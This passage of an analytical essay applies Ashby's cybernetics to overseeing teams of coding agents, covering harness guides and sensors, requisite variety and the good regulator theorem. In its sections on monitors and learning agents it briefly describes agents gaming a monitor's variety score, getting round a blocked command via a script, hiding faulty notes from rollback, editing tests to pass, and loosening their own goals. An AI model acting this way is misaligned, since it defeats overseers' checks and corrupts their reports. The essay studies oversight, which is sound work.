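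Böckeler also separates computational controls from inferential ones. Computational controls are ordinary programs that run quickly and give reliable results. Inferential controls rely on a language model's judgement and can assess meaning, but they cost more and their results vary.

| | Computational | Inferential |
|---|---|---|
| Guide | A tool that applies ready-made code changes | Written coding conventions |
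| Sensor | Tests, type checkers, rules about which modules may use each other | A code review by a language model |

On her account, an agent with only sensors keeps repeating mistakes, while one with only guides never finds out whether the rules worked. Sensors that need little computation can run on every change, and those that need more can run later. Others check for gradual decay, such as code that is no longer used. When a mistake recurs, a person improves the guides and sensors. This outer loop is a little like ultrastability, since it changes how the system responds, but the person usually has some idea of what went wrong and doesn't have to search at random.

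Böckeler writes that the harness "acts like a cybernetic governor" because it regulates the code towards a desired state. The comparison is loose because a steam engine's governor works by feedback alone, and the harness does not. She acknowledges that sensors reliably catch duplicated code and missing tests but often miss misunderstood instructions and unnecessary features. No sensor can establish that a program is correct if nobody clearly specified what it should do. Ashby's theory has the same limit because it takes the acceptable outcomes as given.

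In her acknowledgements, Böckeler thanks her colleague Kief Morris for bringing up cybernetics. This is unusually direct evidence of how the idea reached her, but Morris was suggesting a way to describe controls that programmers already used. She also says that she used the language model Claude for research and to polish her wording. This makes influence harder to trace, because an old term can now reach an article through a model's training text as well as through a colleague or a book.

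Böckeler's earlier memo, *Harness Engineering* (17 February 2026), describes how a team at OpenAI worked with coding agents. She sorts the team's practices into context engineering (giving the agent the right information), architectural constraints, and "garbage collection", in which agents periodically look for inconsistencies. The original memo does not mention guides, sensors or cybernetics, though a preface she added later mentions the first two. The closest it comes to these ideas is a quotation from the OpenAI team about feedback loops and control systems.

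Six weeks later, Böckeler had sorted the same practices into new categories. Documentation became a guide, an automatic check of the architecture became a sensor, and garbage collection became a sensor that runs continuously. These cybernetic terms helped her organise her observations, and they raise the useful question of which sensor checks whether a given guide is working. But in the memo she had already identified the most serious gap without them, that the OpenAI team said nothing about verifying that the software did what it should. In the April article she calls this gap the "behaviour harness" and leaves it open.

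A copy of Böckeler's article *Harness Engineering* from September 2026 does not mention Ashby. An online guide with a chapter of the same name does cite Ashby's law of requisite variety when discussing her harness templates, which are ready-made sets of guides and sensors for common kinds of program. The reasoning is that committing to one kind of program narrows what the agent can produce, so a manageable set of controls can cover it. The reference to the law may come from the guide's writer or from another version of the article, so it is poor evidence that the law shaped Böckeler's scheme.

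One of her colleagues draws openly on Ashby in Thoughtworks' *Cybernetics and the “human-on-the-loop” in agentic coding*, which begins with his law of requisite variety (examined in the next section). Agents produce more changes than one person can understand, so somebody who insists on reading everything will either slow the agents down or approve code blindly. The article recommends that this person step back, filter the information coming from the agents with a dashboard, and amplify the instructions going to them with a file of design principles that every agent reads. It credits Beer's Viable System Model and Fredmund Malik, who brought the model into management teaching at St Gallen in Switzerland in the 1980s, so there is a documented link between Beer and this advice on running coding agents.

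The author also sees a danger in filtering. One example in the article replaces 200 daily logs with an alert that goes off when a success rate falls below 98 per cent. If the rate is the share of 200 runs that succeed, four failures a day would never trigger the alert, even if all four had the same serious cause. The author therefore recommends that the developer thoroughly review three randomly chosen complex changes each week. This practice comes from lean manufacturing, where managers go to see the work for themselves, but cybernetics also gives a reason for it. Conant and Ashby argued that a good regulator must be a model of what it regulates, and a developer who sees only the dashboard will have an outdated model. The article's examples are hypothetical, and it reports no results from a team that worked this way.

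### Six laws for agents

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* that cybernetics is the missing science of agents. Their title echoes Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*. They compare a language model to the unreliable components from which Qian Xuesen, in *Engineering Cybernetics* (1954), hoped to build reliable systems. They match six classical laws to six principles for designing agents.

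| Classical law | Principle for agents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Respond to the results of each action | After a failed test, reject any edit that comes without a diagnosis |
| Requisite variety | Match the agent's distinctions and actions to the variety of the task | Arrange tools in levels, from single commands to whole scripts |
| Homeostasis | Keep the goal from drifting | Restate the goal every 20 to 50 steps |
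| The black box (learning about a system from its inputs and outputs) | Treat documentation as a hypothesis | Run harmless read-only commands before changing anything |
| Second-order cybernetics | Monitor the agent's own reasoning | Detect repeated actions |
| Channel capacity (the limit on how much information a channel can carry) | Keep the agent's working text short and relevant | Replace the full record of a failed repair with its cause |

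Wang and colleagues, who include two of the field's strongest advocates of cybernetics, say that engineers arrived at tool loops, memories and harnesses by trial and error. Their testimony counts against the idea that these practices descend from cybernetics. They answer the objection that their proposal is nothing new by saying that cybernetics explains why the existing practices work and shows which ones are missing.

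One of the six translations changes the original idea considerably. In Ashby's ultrastable autopilot, the outer loop changes the connections but never the limits on the aeroplane's roll. Wang and colleagues attribute to ultrastability an outer loop that revises the acceptable region when the system keeps leaving it. An autopilot built this way could respond to a persistent roll by accepting a tilted plane, and an agent could respond to repeated test failures by rewriting the requirements. Wang and colleagues offer safeguards, including a written justification and referral to a person, and some goals do turn out to be mistaken. But Ashby's theory does not support letting a regulator loosen its own limits.

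The paper states a position and tests none of the principles. The authors call their recommendations specific and falsifiable, and the rule about diagnosing failed tests is specific enough to try. Elsewhere they use letters instead of numbers for the deciding values, such as how far a search must stray from the original question before the agent counts as having drifted. They also assert, without data, that present agents in code generation, computer use and automated research lack self-monitoring. This claim is too strong, because OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, already had a detector in 2024 that stopped an agent when it kept repeating an action and getting the same result.

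In an appendix, Wang and colleagues extend the principles to several agents. They point out that a team's variety depends on how its members' abilities overlap. Suppose a team has two agents, only one acts at a time, and each can make eight different responses. If both have the same eight, the team still has only eight (3 bits), and the second agent is a spare. If their responses are all different, the team has sixteen (4 bits) but no spare. A designer therefore has to choose between a team that covers more situations and one that can keep working if an agent fails.

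The appendix also says that an agent may need to leave its own goal for a while to help the team, so a coordinator has to distinguish useful departures from drift. For instance, a software agent told to finish the payments page might rightly stop to repair a shared database. A monitor with access only to that agent's instructions could not judge whether the departure was useful. The point is sound, but the paper does not explain how the coordinator would make that judgment, and its detailed applications all concern single agents.

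### Second-order cybernetics

The fifth principle comes from Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist who ran the Illinois laboratory where Ashby taught. In the 1970s he distinguished the cybernetics of observed systems from the cybernetics of observing systems. The latter, now called second-order cybernetics, includes the observer in what it studies. An engineer who studies a thermostat usually leaves herself out of the description, although she chose the set point and decided to measure temperature. Von Foerster wanted a theory that would also cover her choices and what they prevent her from noticing. With a team of agents, the person who reads the dashboard is part of the system, because what she measures affects what the agents do, and their behaviour affects what she measures next.

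Wang and colleagues give this a narrower meaning. They write a second-order regulator as R′: H → K(R), where R is the ordinary regulator, H is the record of its past performance and K(R) is the set of control rules that could replace its present ones. The second-order regulator uses the record to choose a rule from that set. A monitor would fit the formula if it made an agent try another method after the same command had failed five times.

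By this definition, some of their examples are not second-order. One is majority voting, which selects the most common answer from several agents but does not change how any of them works.

The term would be useful if it led to a prediction that ordinary feedback did not. Wang and colleagues come close to making one when they claim that feedback from the environment cannot correct failures in an agent's own reasoning, such as loops. A researcher could test this by giving some agents clearer error messages, some a monitor that detects repeated actions, some both, and some neither. If the claim is right, clearer messages alone should not reduce the number of loops. That would be surprising, because a better error message often lets a programmer stop repeating a mistake.

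Even a favourable result would be stronger evidence that the monitor works than that calling it "second-order" helps. Like a thermostat, the monitor compares a measured quantity, in this case the agent's behaviour, with a limit and acts when the quantity crosses it. A designer could drop the term "second-order" without changing the monitor or its expected effect.

Von Foerster's fuller idea also suggests that the monitor will change the behaviour it measures. Wang and colleagues propose tracking the variety of a research agent's searches. An agent that alternates between two queries over eight searches scores 1 bit, while one that makes eight different searches scores 3 bits. A monitor set to intervene below 2 bits would catch the first agent. But if it then prompts the agent to vary its searches, the agent could word the same question in eight ways and score 3 bits without learning anything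 new. This prediction does not require second-order cybernetics, because economists and social scientists have warned since the 1970s that people distort a measure once it becomes a target.

### The case for a systems theory

In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues at IBM Research (2025) argue that AI developers underestimate both the abilities and the risks of agents because they study models one at a time. The paper focuses more on what a whole can do that its parts cannot than on regulation. It cites Wiener, Ashby and Bertalanffy in defining systems theory.

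Their argument begins with "functional agency", which requires a system to generate actions towards a goal, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. The thermostat, a standard example in cybernetics, fails because it cannot adapt. Ashby's ultrastable autopilot would meet the requirement to adapt but not the one to represent outcomes, because it tries new connections without representing what they will do.

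They then argue that a system can have more functional agency than any of its members, and suggest how. Tools let an agent explore its surroundings, as infants learn by handling objects. Reducing prediction errors might produce an understanding of causes, as some neuroscientists believe it does in the brain. Agents that tell one another how confident they are might come to recognise their own mistakes. These mechanisms all come from psychology and neuroscience rather than from Wiener or Ashby. The paper presents them as possibilities and reports no experiment, and its authors say they know of no agent system that explicitly uses the brain-like method of prediction they describe.

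Their most useful point for coordination is that two agents together can have some freedom over their goals, even when each only chooses how to carry out the goal it has been given. This happens because an agent that hands part of a task to another sets the second agent's goal. With each further handover, the person's original instructions constrain the subgoals less. If every handover preserved nine-tenths of the original requirements, for example, only about 59 per cent would survive five handovers. Miehling and colleagues ask who should monitor the subgoals, since people are too slow and a monitoring agent raises the same problem again. Ashby's view that stability belongs to the whole system is consistent with this concern, but neither he nor they provide a method.

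### Useful words or decoration

The best case for applying cybernetic terms to a new practice after the fact is that they connect it to established results. A designer who sees a late code review as a delayed sensor can learn from control engineering to make smaller changes between reviews, because large corrections based on old readings can make a system swing back and forth. The terms can also reveal an omission. For example, a team with pages of written rules may realise that it has no sensor to check whether the agents follow them. In the Thoughtworks article, the need for an accurate model leads to a recommendation to look past the dashboard.

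Terms such as "feedback" and "system" are so general that every program that checks its work has feedback and every team that divides its work can pass for a system. Dao, Lam and colleagues (2026) say in *Agentic Design Patterns* that they derived their framework from "the first principles of system theory", but they cite nothing by Wiener, Ashby or Bertalanffy. The principle they apply is to break an agent into parts, and they cite a software architecture textbook for it. Their framework has five subsystems and twelve reusable patterns, and they base several of the patterns on a well-known 1995 catalogue of software designs. The subsystems and patterns would be the same without the term "system-theoretic". The authors acknowledge that the framework is mainly conceptual and still needs measurement.

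Present writers make the least use of the more exact parts of the old theory. Wang and colleagues give the standard feedback equation, but note that an agent receives its feedback as text, such as an error message, rather than as a number. None of these writers measures the gain or delay of an agent team, so the advice about smaller corrections remains qualitative.

On this evidence, the vocabulary is most useful as a checklist for finding missing controls, and Böckeler's scheme is the clearest example. The vocabulary is decorative in Dao and colleagues' work, where the design would be the same without it. A fair trial, which none of these writers reports, would give two groups of engineers the same coding agent, teach the cybernetic scheme to one group, and count the faults each group let through.

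## Theorems on requisite variety

Thoughtworks' advice on reviewing agents' code is based on Ashby's law of requisite variety, which is also one of the six laws that Wang and colleagues recommend to designers. But people often quote the law without one of its assumptions, and it is false without that assumption.

### The table of outcomes

Ashby presents the law as a game between D, the source of disturbances, and R, the regulator. They have a table in front of them. D picks a row, R sees which one and picks a column, and the cell where the two meet gives the outcome. In this example from *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, R has complete control:

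| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can get outcome *a* every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could get *b* or *c* every time just as easily.

If there are more rows than columns, R may be unable to prevent several different outcomes. Ashby's law sets a minimum on their number when no outcome occurs twice in the same column. In that case, if D has r possible moves (rows) and R has c (columns), at least r ÷ c different outcomes will have occurred once D has made every move.

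In this example, D has nine possible disturbances and R has three responses. A pointer starts at 0, D pushes it 0 to 8 places to the right, and R can then move it back 0, 1 or 2 places. The table gives the pointer's final position, with R's best choices in bold.

| D's push | Back 0 | Back 1 | Back 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | −1 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | **0** | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | **0** |
| 3 | **3** | 2 | 1 |
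| 4 | 4 | **3** | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | **3** |
| 6 | **6** | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | **6** | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | **6** |

No position occurs twice in a column, because different pushes followed by the same correction end in different places. With three columns, R can therefore produce any one position in at most three rows, so the nine rows need at least three positions. R can reach this minimum by reducing the nine possible positions to 0, 3 and 6.

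R cannot always reach the minimum. In the nine-by-three table Ashby uses to illustrate the law, R's best play still leaves five outcomes. One row leads to the same outcome whatever R does, and that outcome appears nowhere else in the table. Having enough responses is therefore necessary but not sufficient for control.

Ashby stated that the law of requisite variety does not depend on experiment, so no new device could overturn it. He compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot.

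### The law in bits

If V stands for variety in bits, division becomes subtraction:

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

V_D is the base-2 logarithm of the number of disturbances, and V_R and V_O are the same for the responses and for the outcomes that occur. With nine disturbances (V_D = 3.170 bits) and three responses (V_R = 1.585 bits), V_O is at least 1.585 bits, or three outcomes. R would need nine different responses to hold the pointer at a single position (V_O = 0 bits).

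R needs fewer responses when the goal is looser. If positions 0, 1 and 2 are all acceptable, corrections of 0, 3 and 6 places are enough. A designer therefore has to decide which outcomes to treat as equally good before working out how many responses a regulator needs.

Ashby also proved a version for disturbances that keep arriving, some more often than others. It uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits and is lower when some possibilities are much more likely than others:

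H(E) ≥ H(D) + H_D(R) − H(R)

H(E) is the uncertainty in the outcome, H(D) in the disturbance and H(R) in the regulator's response. H_D(R) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once someone knows the disturbance. If the regulator responds at random, H(R) may be large, but H_D(R) is just as large and the two cancel. Only the part of the response's variety that depends on the disturbance can reduce uncertainty in the outcome. Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication.

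One of Ashby's exercises applies the law of requisite variety to a ship. The bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, a total of about 6.3 bits per second. Since experience shows that ships can normally steer safely with these controls, Ashby asks the reader to estimate the most variety that wind, traffic and shoals can normally present.

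### The condition that people leave out

Suppose R gets a fourth option, which returns the pointer to 0 from any position. R can now use this one response against all nine disturbances. The law still holds, but it no longer applies to this table, because the new column contains the same outcome nine times.

Software has many responses that each correct several different faults. By restoring the last version that passed its tests, a developer can remove any of nine different bugs with one command, without knowing which one occurred. Counting the possible bugs and the available commands would wrongly suggest that control was impossible.

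Ashby knew this. He excluded tables with repeated outcomes because they made R's game too easy, and in one of his own examples a single response gives the desired outcome against four disturbances out of five. He then extended the law to tables in which an outcome can occur up to k times in a column:

V_O ≥ V_D − log₂ k − V_R

With the reset, k is 9, and its logarithm, 3.170 bits, cancels all the variety of the disturbances. The minimum is then a single outcome, even for a regulator with only one response. To apply the law, one therefore has to know what is in the table as well as its size.

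Wang and colleagues state as a theorem that complete control requires the regulator to have at least as much variety as its environment. Their version omits the condition about repeated outcomes, so the reset is a counterexample to it. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the idea a "limited tautology" and warned that treating it as a general law may lead designers to miss options. The charge of tautology is a weak objection, because every theorem follows from its assumptions. But the warning is fair, and a reset is an option that a designer might miss in this way.

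Rolling back a program does not recall an email or a payment that an agent has already sent. It also discards good work, and how much depends on when the fault occurred. If the designer counts "restored, with an hour lost" and "restored, with a day lost" as different outcomes, the column's nine entries are no longer all the same, and the law's limit partly applies again.

### What information about the state is worth

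Ashby's regulator knows exactly which disturbance has occurred. Most real controllers work from partial or unreliable readings. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a limit on how much such readings can help:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

X is the state of the system and C is the state of the controller. ΔH_closed is the amount of uncertainty about X that the controller can remove with feedback, and ΔH_open is the most it can remove without feedback. The mutual information, I(X;C), is the amount of information C gives about X. Each bit of this information lets the controller remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than it could without feedback.

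Their example is a system that is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, with a controller that can either leave it alone or flip it. Without measuring the state, the controller cannot reduce the uncertainty, because both states remain equally likely whether or not it flips the system. If it measures the state first, it can flip every 1 to a 0, so one bit of information removes one bit of uncertainty. A sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time supplies about 0.53 bits of information. A controller that acts on its readings will leave the system in the wrong state one time in ten, which reduces the uncertainty by the same 0.53 bits.

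The bound applies to resets without any special condition. If the controller could set the system to 0 from either state, it would remove the whole bit of entropy without a sensor, and ΔH_open would include that reduction. Touchette and Lloyd note that a controller does not need information when its actions can force many states into fewer.

*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* defines the first term, the open-loop one, as the most uncertainty that blind action could remove from any starting mixture of states, which can be more than it removes from the actual mixture. Suppose a program has one of four equally likely faults. One tool repairs faults 1 and 2, the other repairs faults 3 and 4, and each leaves the remaining faults alone. A developer who applies either tool blindly reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.5. With a one-bit reading that shows which pair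 the fault belongs to, she can repair it every time, which removes all 2 bits. That exceeds the sum of the 0.5 bits removed blindly and the one-bit reading, but it is within the limit of 2.58 bits. The open-loop term here is 1.58 bits, the amount a tool applied blindly would remove if the program were equally likely to be sound, to have fault 1 or to have fault 2.

*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), which applies similar ideas to reducing drag in turbulent flow, leaves this term out and summarises the result as if mutual information alone limited what a single action can do. That limit is correct for a controller that can only rearrange states, but it would rule out the reset.

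For a team of agents, the bound limits how much a test report can help reduce uncertainty about the final state. A report that can only be "pass" or "fail" supplies at most one bit per run, however much computation produced it, while a report that names the failing part can supply more. The bound does not measure whether the final state is good, because an agent that deletes the database every time also leaves no uncertainty about the result. Touchette and Lloyd describe limiting entropy as necessary but not sufficient for control.

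### Coordination uses up variety

Agents that act together give up some of their freedom to act separately, and adding up a team's variety hides this trade-off. Alexander Siegenfeld and Yaneer Bar-Yam made it precise in a multi-scale version of Ashby's law, first posted in 2022. They define the scale of a behaviour as the number of parts of the system it involves. For example, a team of 20 agents, each with eight possible actions (3 bits), has 60 bits of variety if the agents act independently, but only 3 bits if they must all take the same action.

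| Arrangement | Team's variety | Agents that move together | Variety × agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent acts independently | 60 bits | 1 | 60 |
| Four groups of five, each group in step | 12 bits | 5 | 60 |
| The whole team in step | 3 bits | 20 | 60 |

The product in the last column stays the same because coordination moves variety from small scales to large ones without creating any. This also holds when agents coordinate only some of their choices. If each agent's action consists of three yes-or-no choices and the team makes one of them jointly, there is 1 bit at the scale of the whole team and 40 bits at the scale of single agents, two for each of the 20 agents. The joint bit counts 20 times because it affects every agent, so the total is again 60.

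The multi-scale law requires a team to have, at every scale, at least as much variety as its task demands. A team in lockstep would fail to fix twenty unrelated bugs, because that takes a lot of variety at the smallest scale. Fully independent agents have twenty times as much variety as the team in lockstep, but they would fail to move a whole program to one of several new date formats, because that requires all the agents to make the same choice.

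This explains why adding more agents, or more varied ones, may not help with a task that needs agreement. It also gives a designer a reason to coordinate only the choices that affect other agents. The law relies on an assumption like Ashby's, that different conditions call for different responses. The total also stays fixed only if each agent's range of actions stays the same, so an agent that acquires a new tool would raise the total.

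### One reviewer and twenty agents

Variety arguments are now common in discussions of whether people can oversee AI agents. Suppose one person reviews a team of 20 agents, and in each round every agent can be in any of eight distinguishable fault states, counting "no fault" as one. That is 3 bits per agent and 60 bits for the team, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ combinations. The reviewer has 16 possible responses, or 4 bits. If Ashby's law applies, the reviewer cannot reduce the variety of outcomes below 56 bits, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ different outcomes.

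The shortfall is real only under conditions that few teams meet. The agents must be able to fail in every combination, and any given response must lead to a different outcome for each combination. There must be only one acceptable outcome, and the reviewer must have only one response per round, with nobody else correcting anything.

Time is the simplest factor. If the faults don't change while the reviewer works, 15 successive responses have a combined variety of 60 bits. At one response a minute, Ashby's law would then allow full correction in 15 minutes, though the agents may have built on the mistakes by then.

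Filtering reduces what a reviewer sees without changing what can go wrong. A dashboard that marks each agent only as sound or faulty, for example, cuts 60 bits to 20. If the same remedy works for all seven faults, such as restarting the agent, the reviewer doesn't need to know which fault occurred. If two of the faults need different remedies, the reviewer will sometimes choose the wrong one because the dashboard doesn't distinguish between them.

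When faults are correlated, there are fewer combinations to deal with. Ashby's example is British traffic lights, whose three lamps could show eight combinations but show only four, so their variety is 2 bits rather than 3. If all 20 agents run on the same model and always fail in the same way at the same time, the team has only eight joint states, and 16 responses may be enough. However, every failure then affects the whole team, and no agent can catch another's mistake.

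Rare faults also reduce the average load. If each agent is free of faults 99 per cent of the time and its seven possible faults are equally likely the rest of the time, the entropy of the whole team is only about 2.2 bits per round. In 82 rounds out of 100, no agent has a fault. But the load is far above average in a round when five agents fail at once.

Correcting faults locally is the most dependable way to close the gap, because it adds regulators rather than hiding disturbances. Berrisford gives the example of the kidneys and the liver, which regulate different properties of the blood without sharing information. If each agent uses its own tests to catch and repair most of its faults, the reviewer handles only the rest.

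| Situation | Variety left for the reviewer | Shortfall with 16 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent faults, with a separate response for each combination | 60 bits | 56 bits |
| One remedy per agent, whatever its fault | 20 bits | 16 bits |
| Local tests repair everything except one kind of fault in four agents | 4 bits | None |
| All agents always share the same fault | 3 bits | None |
| Rolling back the whole project is acceptable in every case | 0 bits | None |

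"None" means only that Ashby's law no longer rules out full control. The reviewer still needs the right 16 responses and has to know when to use them.

Ashby made the kind of leap that this example shows to be risky. He wrote that Hitler's control over Germany, in the sense of regulation, amounted to exactly one man-power, though he added that the claim would have to be tested in the future. He had no table of outcomes for Germany. An order such as a curfew can have the same effect on millions of people at once if others enforce it.

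### Two recent uses of the law

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply the law to companies that run large numbers of agents. They argue that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially", because the variety of the agents' behaviour grows with their number while a person's stays fixed. They offer two inequalities to support this. In the first, A is the agents' behaviour and O is the oversight system:

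H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

The right-hand side is the mutual information between A and O, which cannot exceed H(O), so the inequality holds for every overseer, good or bad. For example, a supervisor who tosses a coin to decide whether to approve the agents' work has an H(O) of 1 bit and no information about the agents, but still satisfies the inequality.

Their second inequality does exclude some arrangements:

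V_human × G ≥ V_agents

G is the "gain" from tools such as automatic triage, summaries and rules for escalating problems. Telukunta and colleagues want companies to calculate this for the busiest moment and block deployment if there is a gap. For the reviewer with 20 agents, G has to be about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ if variety is a count of states, or 15 if it is in bits. It is hard to see how measuring a triage tool would produce either number.

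The inequality also leaves out Ashby's condition about repeated outcomes, although the framework recommends controls such as kill switches and rollback, which are valuable because one response works against many faults. The framework's three empirical studies classify documented failures, software tools and public deployments, so they do not test the mathematical claim.

Some of the practical advice is sound even without the inequality. Telukunta and colleagues recommend that agents handle routine problems automatically, that an AI system investigate harder ones, and that people decide the rest, which combines local correction with filtering. They also warn that a company that automates the deployment of agents will end up with more agents than it can oversee. Going from 20 agents to 40 would double the variety from 60 bits to 120 if the new agents' faults were independent and needed separate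 responses.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, use the law more loosely. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they list requisite variety as one of its four requirements. They take variety to cover how much power a system has to intervene, how often it can intervene, and whether its decisions will use that power.

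The difference between what a system can do and what it will do has an exact counterpart in Ashby's entropy formula, where H(R) depends on how often R uses each response. Suppose the reviewer with 16 responses approves the work 99 times in 100 and divides the remaining cases evenly among the other 15. The 16 responses allow up to 4 bits of variety, but the reviewer uses only about 0.12. This is fine if the agents' work is sound 99 per cent of the time. If faults are common, the reviewer cannot be correcting most of them. A company could calculate the variety in use from its approval records, which makes it a more useful measure than the number of responses available.

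Power is different from variety. A stronger pump may put out a fire that a weaker one cannot, even though both have the same five settings. In Ashby's scheme, the stronger pump changes the entries in the table but not the number of columns. Chin and colleagues are right that control needs enough force, but Ashby's theorem does not cover force, and calling it "variety" may suggest a proof that does not exist.

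### When the agents learn

Ashby's game begins with a complete table, which he describes as the hard external world that the would-be regulator has to take for granted. With learning agents, nobody can write out the table in advance.

One reason is that the list of disturbances is open-ended. An agent with access to a company's email, files and payments may fail in ways that nobody has thought of. If nine known disturbances are already too many for a regulator, discovering a tenth cannot make its task easier, so a proof that control is impossible still holds as long as the existing entries do not change. But a check that the regulator has enough responses covers only the listed disturbances, so it has to be redone when a new one is found.

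The agents can also change the entries in the table. In Ashby's game, D can choose the most awkward row every time but cannot do this. Suppose a reviewer blocks a dangerous command, and the agent learns to get the same result by writing a script. The same disturbance and response now lead to a different outcome. Similarly, a rollback that used to repair everything may stop working if the agent has saved its faulty notes somewhere the rollback does not reach.

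Ashby's remedy of widening the system's boundary also works for the table if the agent's internal condition counts as part of the disturbance. If nine disturbances can each meet an agent in any of 1,000 internal conditions, the enlarged table has 9,000 rows, and the law still applies. Ashby treated electrical noise this way, but warned that thinking about the noise differently does not remove it, since the regulator now needs a more complex way of responding. Learning can also help the regulator by adding columns to the table, for instance when a reviewing agent works out a new kind of repair.

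The hardest problem in quantifying the law is deciding which states count as different. Berrisford points out that a thermostat's dial may have 100 marks in Celsius and more in Fahrenheit, but the thermostat can only switch the heater on or off, so only two states of the room matter to it. The problem is much worse with text. One of Ashby's exercises assumes 10 bits of variety per English word. On that assumption, a 100-word message from an agent has 1,000 bits, which would overwhelm any reviewer, though the reviewer may only need to know whether to approve it.

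Whether a machine still looks predictable after an observer groups its states depends on which states are grouped. Ashby describes a machine with five states in which *a* changes to *e*, *c* changes to *a*, *d* changes to *b*, and *b* and *e* stay as they are. An observer who cannot tell *a* from *d*, or *b* from *e*, still sees a perfectly predictable machine with three states. Another observer, who puts *a*, *b* and *c* in one group and *d* and *e* in the other, finds that the first group sometimes changes to the second and sometimes does not.

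A useful grouping of states can stop being useful as an agent learns. "Tests passed" may work as a single state while the agent can pass the tests only by writing working code. If the agent learns to pass them by editing the tests, the label covers both working and broken programs, and the result of approving the work is no longer predictable.

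## Theorems on whether a regulator needs a model

A regulator can have many responses available and still fail if it cannot tell which one fits the situation. Telling which one fits seems to require some kind of model. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) claimed to prove that a regulator must make one. The title became a slogan, but the theorem is much weaker than the title suggests.

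### What Conant and Ashby proved

The setting is close to Ashby's game of disturbances and responses. A system is in one of several states, each with a fixed probability. The regulator responds, and the state and response together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible, meaning that the outcomes are as predictable as they can be. They chose entropy because it also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a net.

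Suppose an orchestrator supervises one agent, which is equally likely to be in any of three states. The table shows when the agent's work will arrive.

| Agent's state | Restart it | Send the file | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck in a loop | on time | late | late |
| Missing a file | late | on time | late |
| Working normally | late | on time | on time |

If the orchestrator restarts a looping agent, sends the file to an agent that lacks it, and leaves a healthy agent alone, the work is always on time, so the entropy of the outcome is zero.

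The proof has two steps. The first shows that an optimal regulator never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes from the same state. Suppose the orchestrator restarts a looping agent half the time and otherwise leaves it alone. The work is on time in five cases out of six, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.65 bits. Shifting probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one always lowers the entropy, so mixing the two responses was not optimal.

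The second step deals with responses that lead to the same outcome. When the agent is working normally, the orchestrator could toss a coin to decide whether to send the file or leave the agent alone, and the work would be on time either way. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex and replace the coin with one fixed choice. The result is a function from states to responses, a rule that gives exactly one response for each state. They call a regulator that follows such a rule a "model" of the system.

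This is a very weak sense of "model". The orchestrator could send the file to healthy agents too, and its rule would then not distinguish "missing a file" from "working normally". If it also had a backup program that always finished the job on time, the simplest rule would be to use the backup every time without checking the agent. That rule is still a function, so it counts as a model. "Good" has a meaning most people wouldn't expect, too. An orchestrator that left looping agents alone and restarted all the others would count as good, because making every job late also gives an entropy of zero.

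### The slogan and its critics

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. He objects that a regulator would count as a model even if it only copied the system's state to its output. He also points out that the proof assumes the regulator knows that state perfectly, although the paper's diagram shows it receiving information about the disturbances instead. Another critic, in *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem*, finds the theorem correct but trivial.

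Conant and Ashby themselves acknowledged that "model" has so many meanings that one could make almost any claim true by adjusting the definition, and that some equally successful regulators are not models. Their theorem does narrow a designer's search, because it shows that random rules are unnecessary. In the example, that leaves only 27 rules to compare.

But people still take the slogan at face value. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects using the theorem to argue that machines are conscious, but fully accepts that regulation needs internal models and gives the thermostat as an example. A thermostat has a "model" in the 1970 sense, since it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, but calling this a model adds nothing to the description.

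*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the claim that a good regulator needs a model, but changes what "model" means. It proves that whenever an agent keeps itself or its surroundings within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment, updated in response to sensory input. The proof covers any regulator that changes state in discrete steps by fixed, non-random rules. However, the beliefs depend partly on the observer's interpretation and may be trivial, so the theorem is little help to a designer deciding what to build into an orchestrator.

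### When a regulator has to store a model

Wentworth's corrected version of the theorem gives the regulator a reason to keep a model, because the regulator receives data about the system and stores a summary of it before it learns which task it faces.

Suppose an orchestrator reads a long test report on a new program but can keep only a short note. Depending on the report, the chance of a serious bug is 10, 40 or 80 per cent. Releasing the program to a few testers is worthwhile if the chance is below 50 per cent, and releasing it to all customers only if it is below 25 per cent. If the orchestrator will only ever decide about testers, its note can be a yes or no. If it may face either decision, the note has to distinguish all three cases, because 10 and 40 per cent call for different decisions about customers, and 40 and 80 per cent for different decisions about testers.

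Wentworth proves the general version under four conditions:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions, on average, given what it knows.
- It has to store information from the first round until the second.
- It stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- The possible tasks are varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities for the system's state would call for different decisions in at least one task.

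The stored summary must then be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the first round of data. Such a summary is a model in a much more useful sense, because the regulator could use it for any of the tasks.

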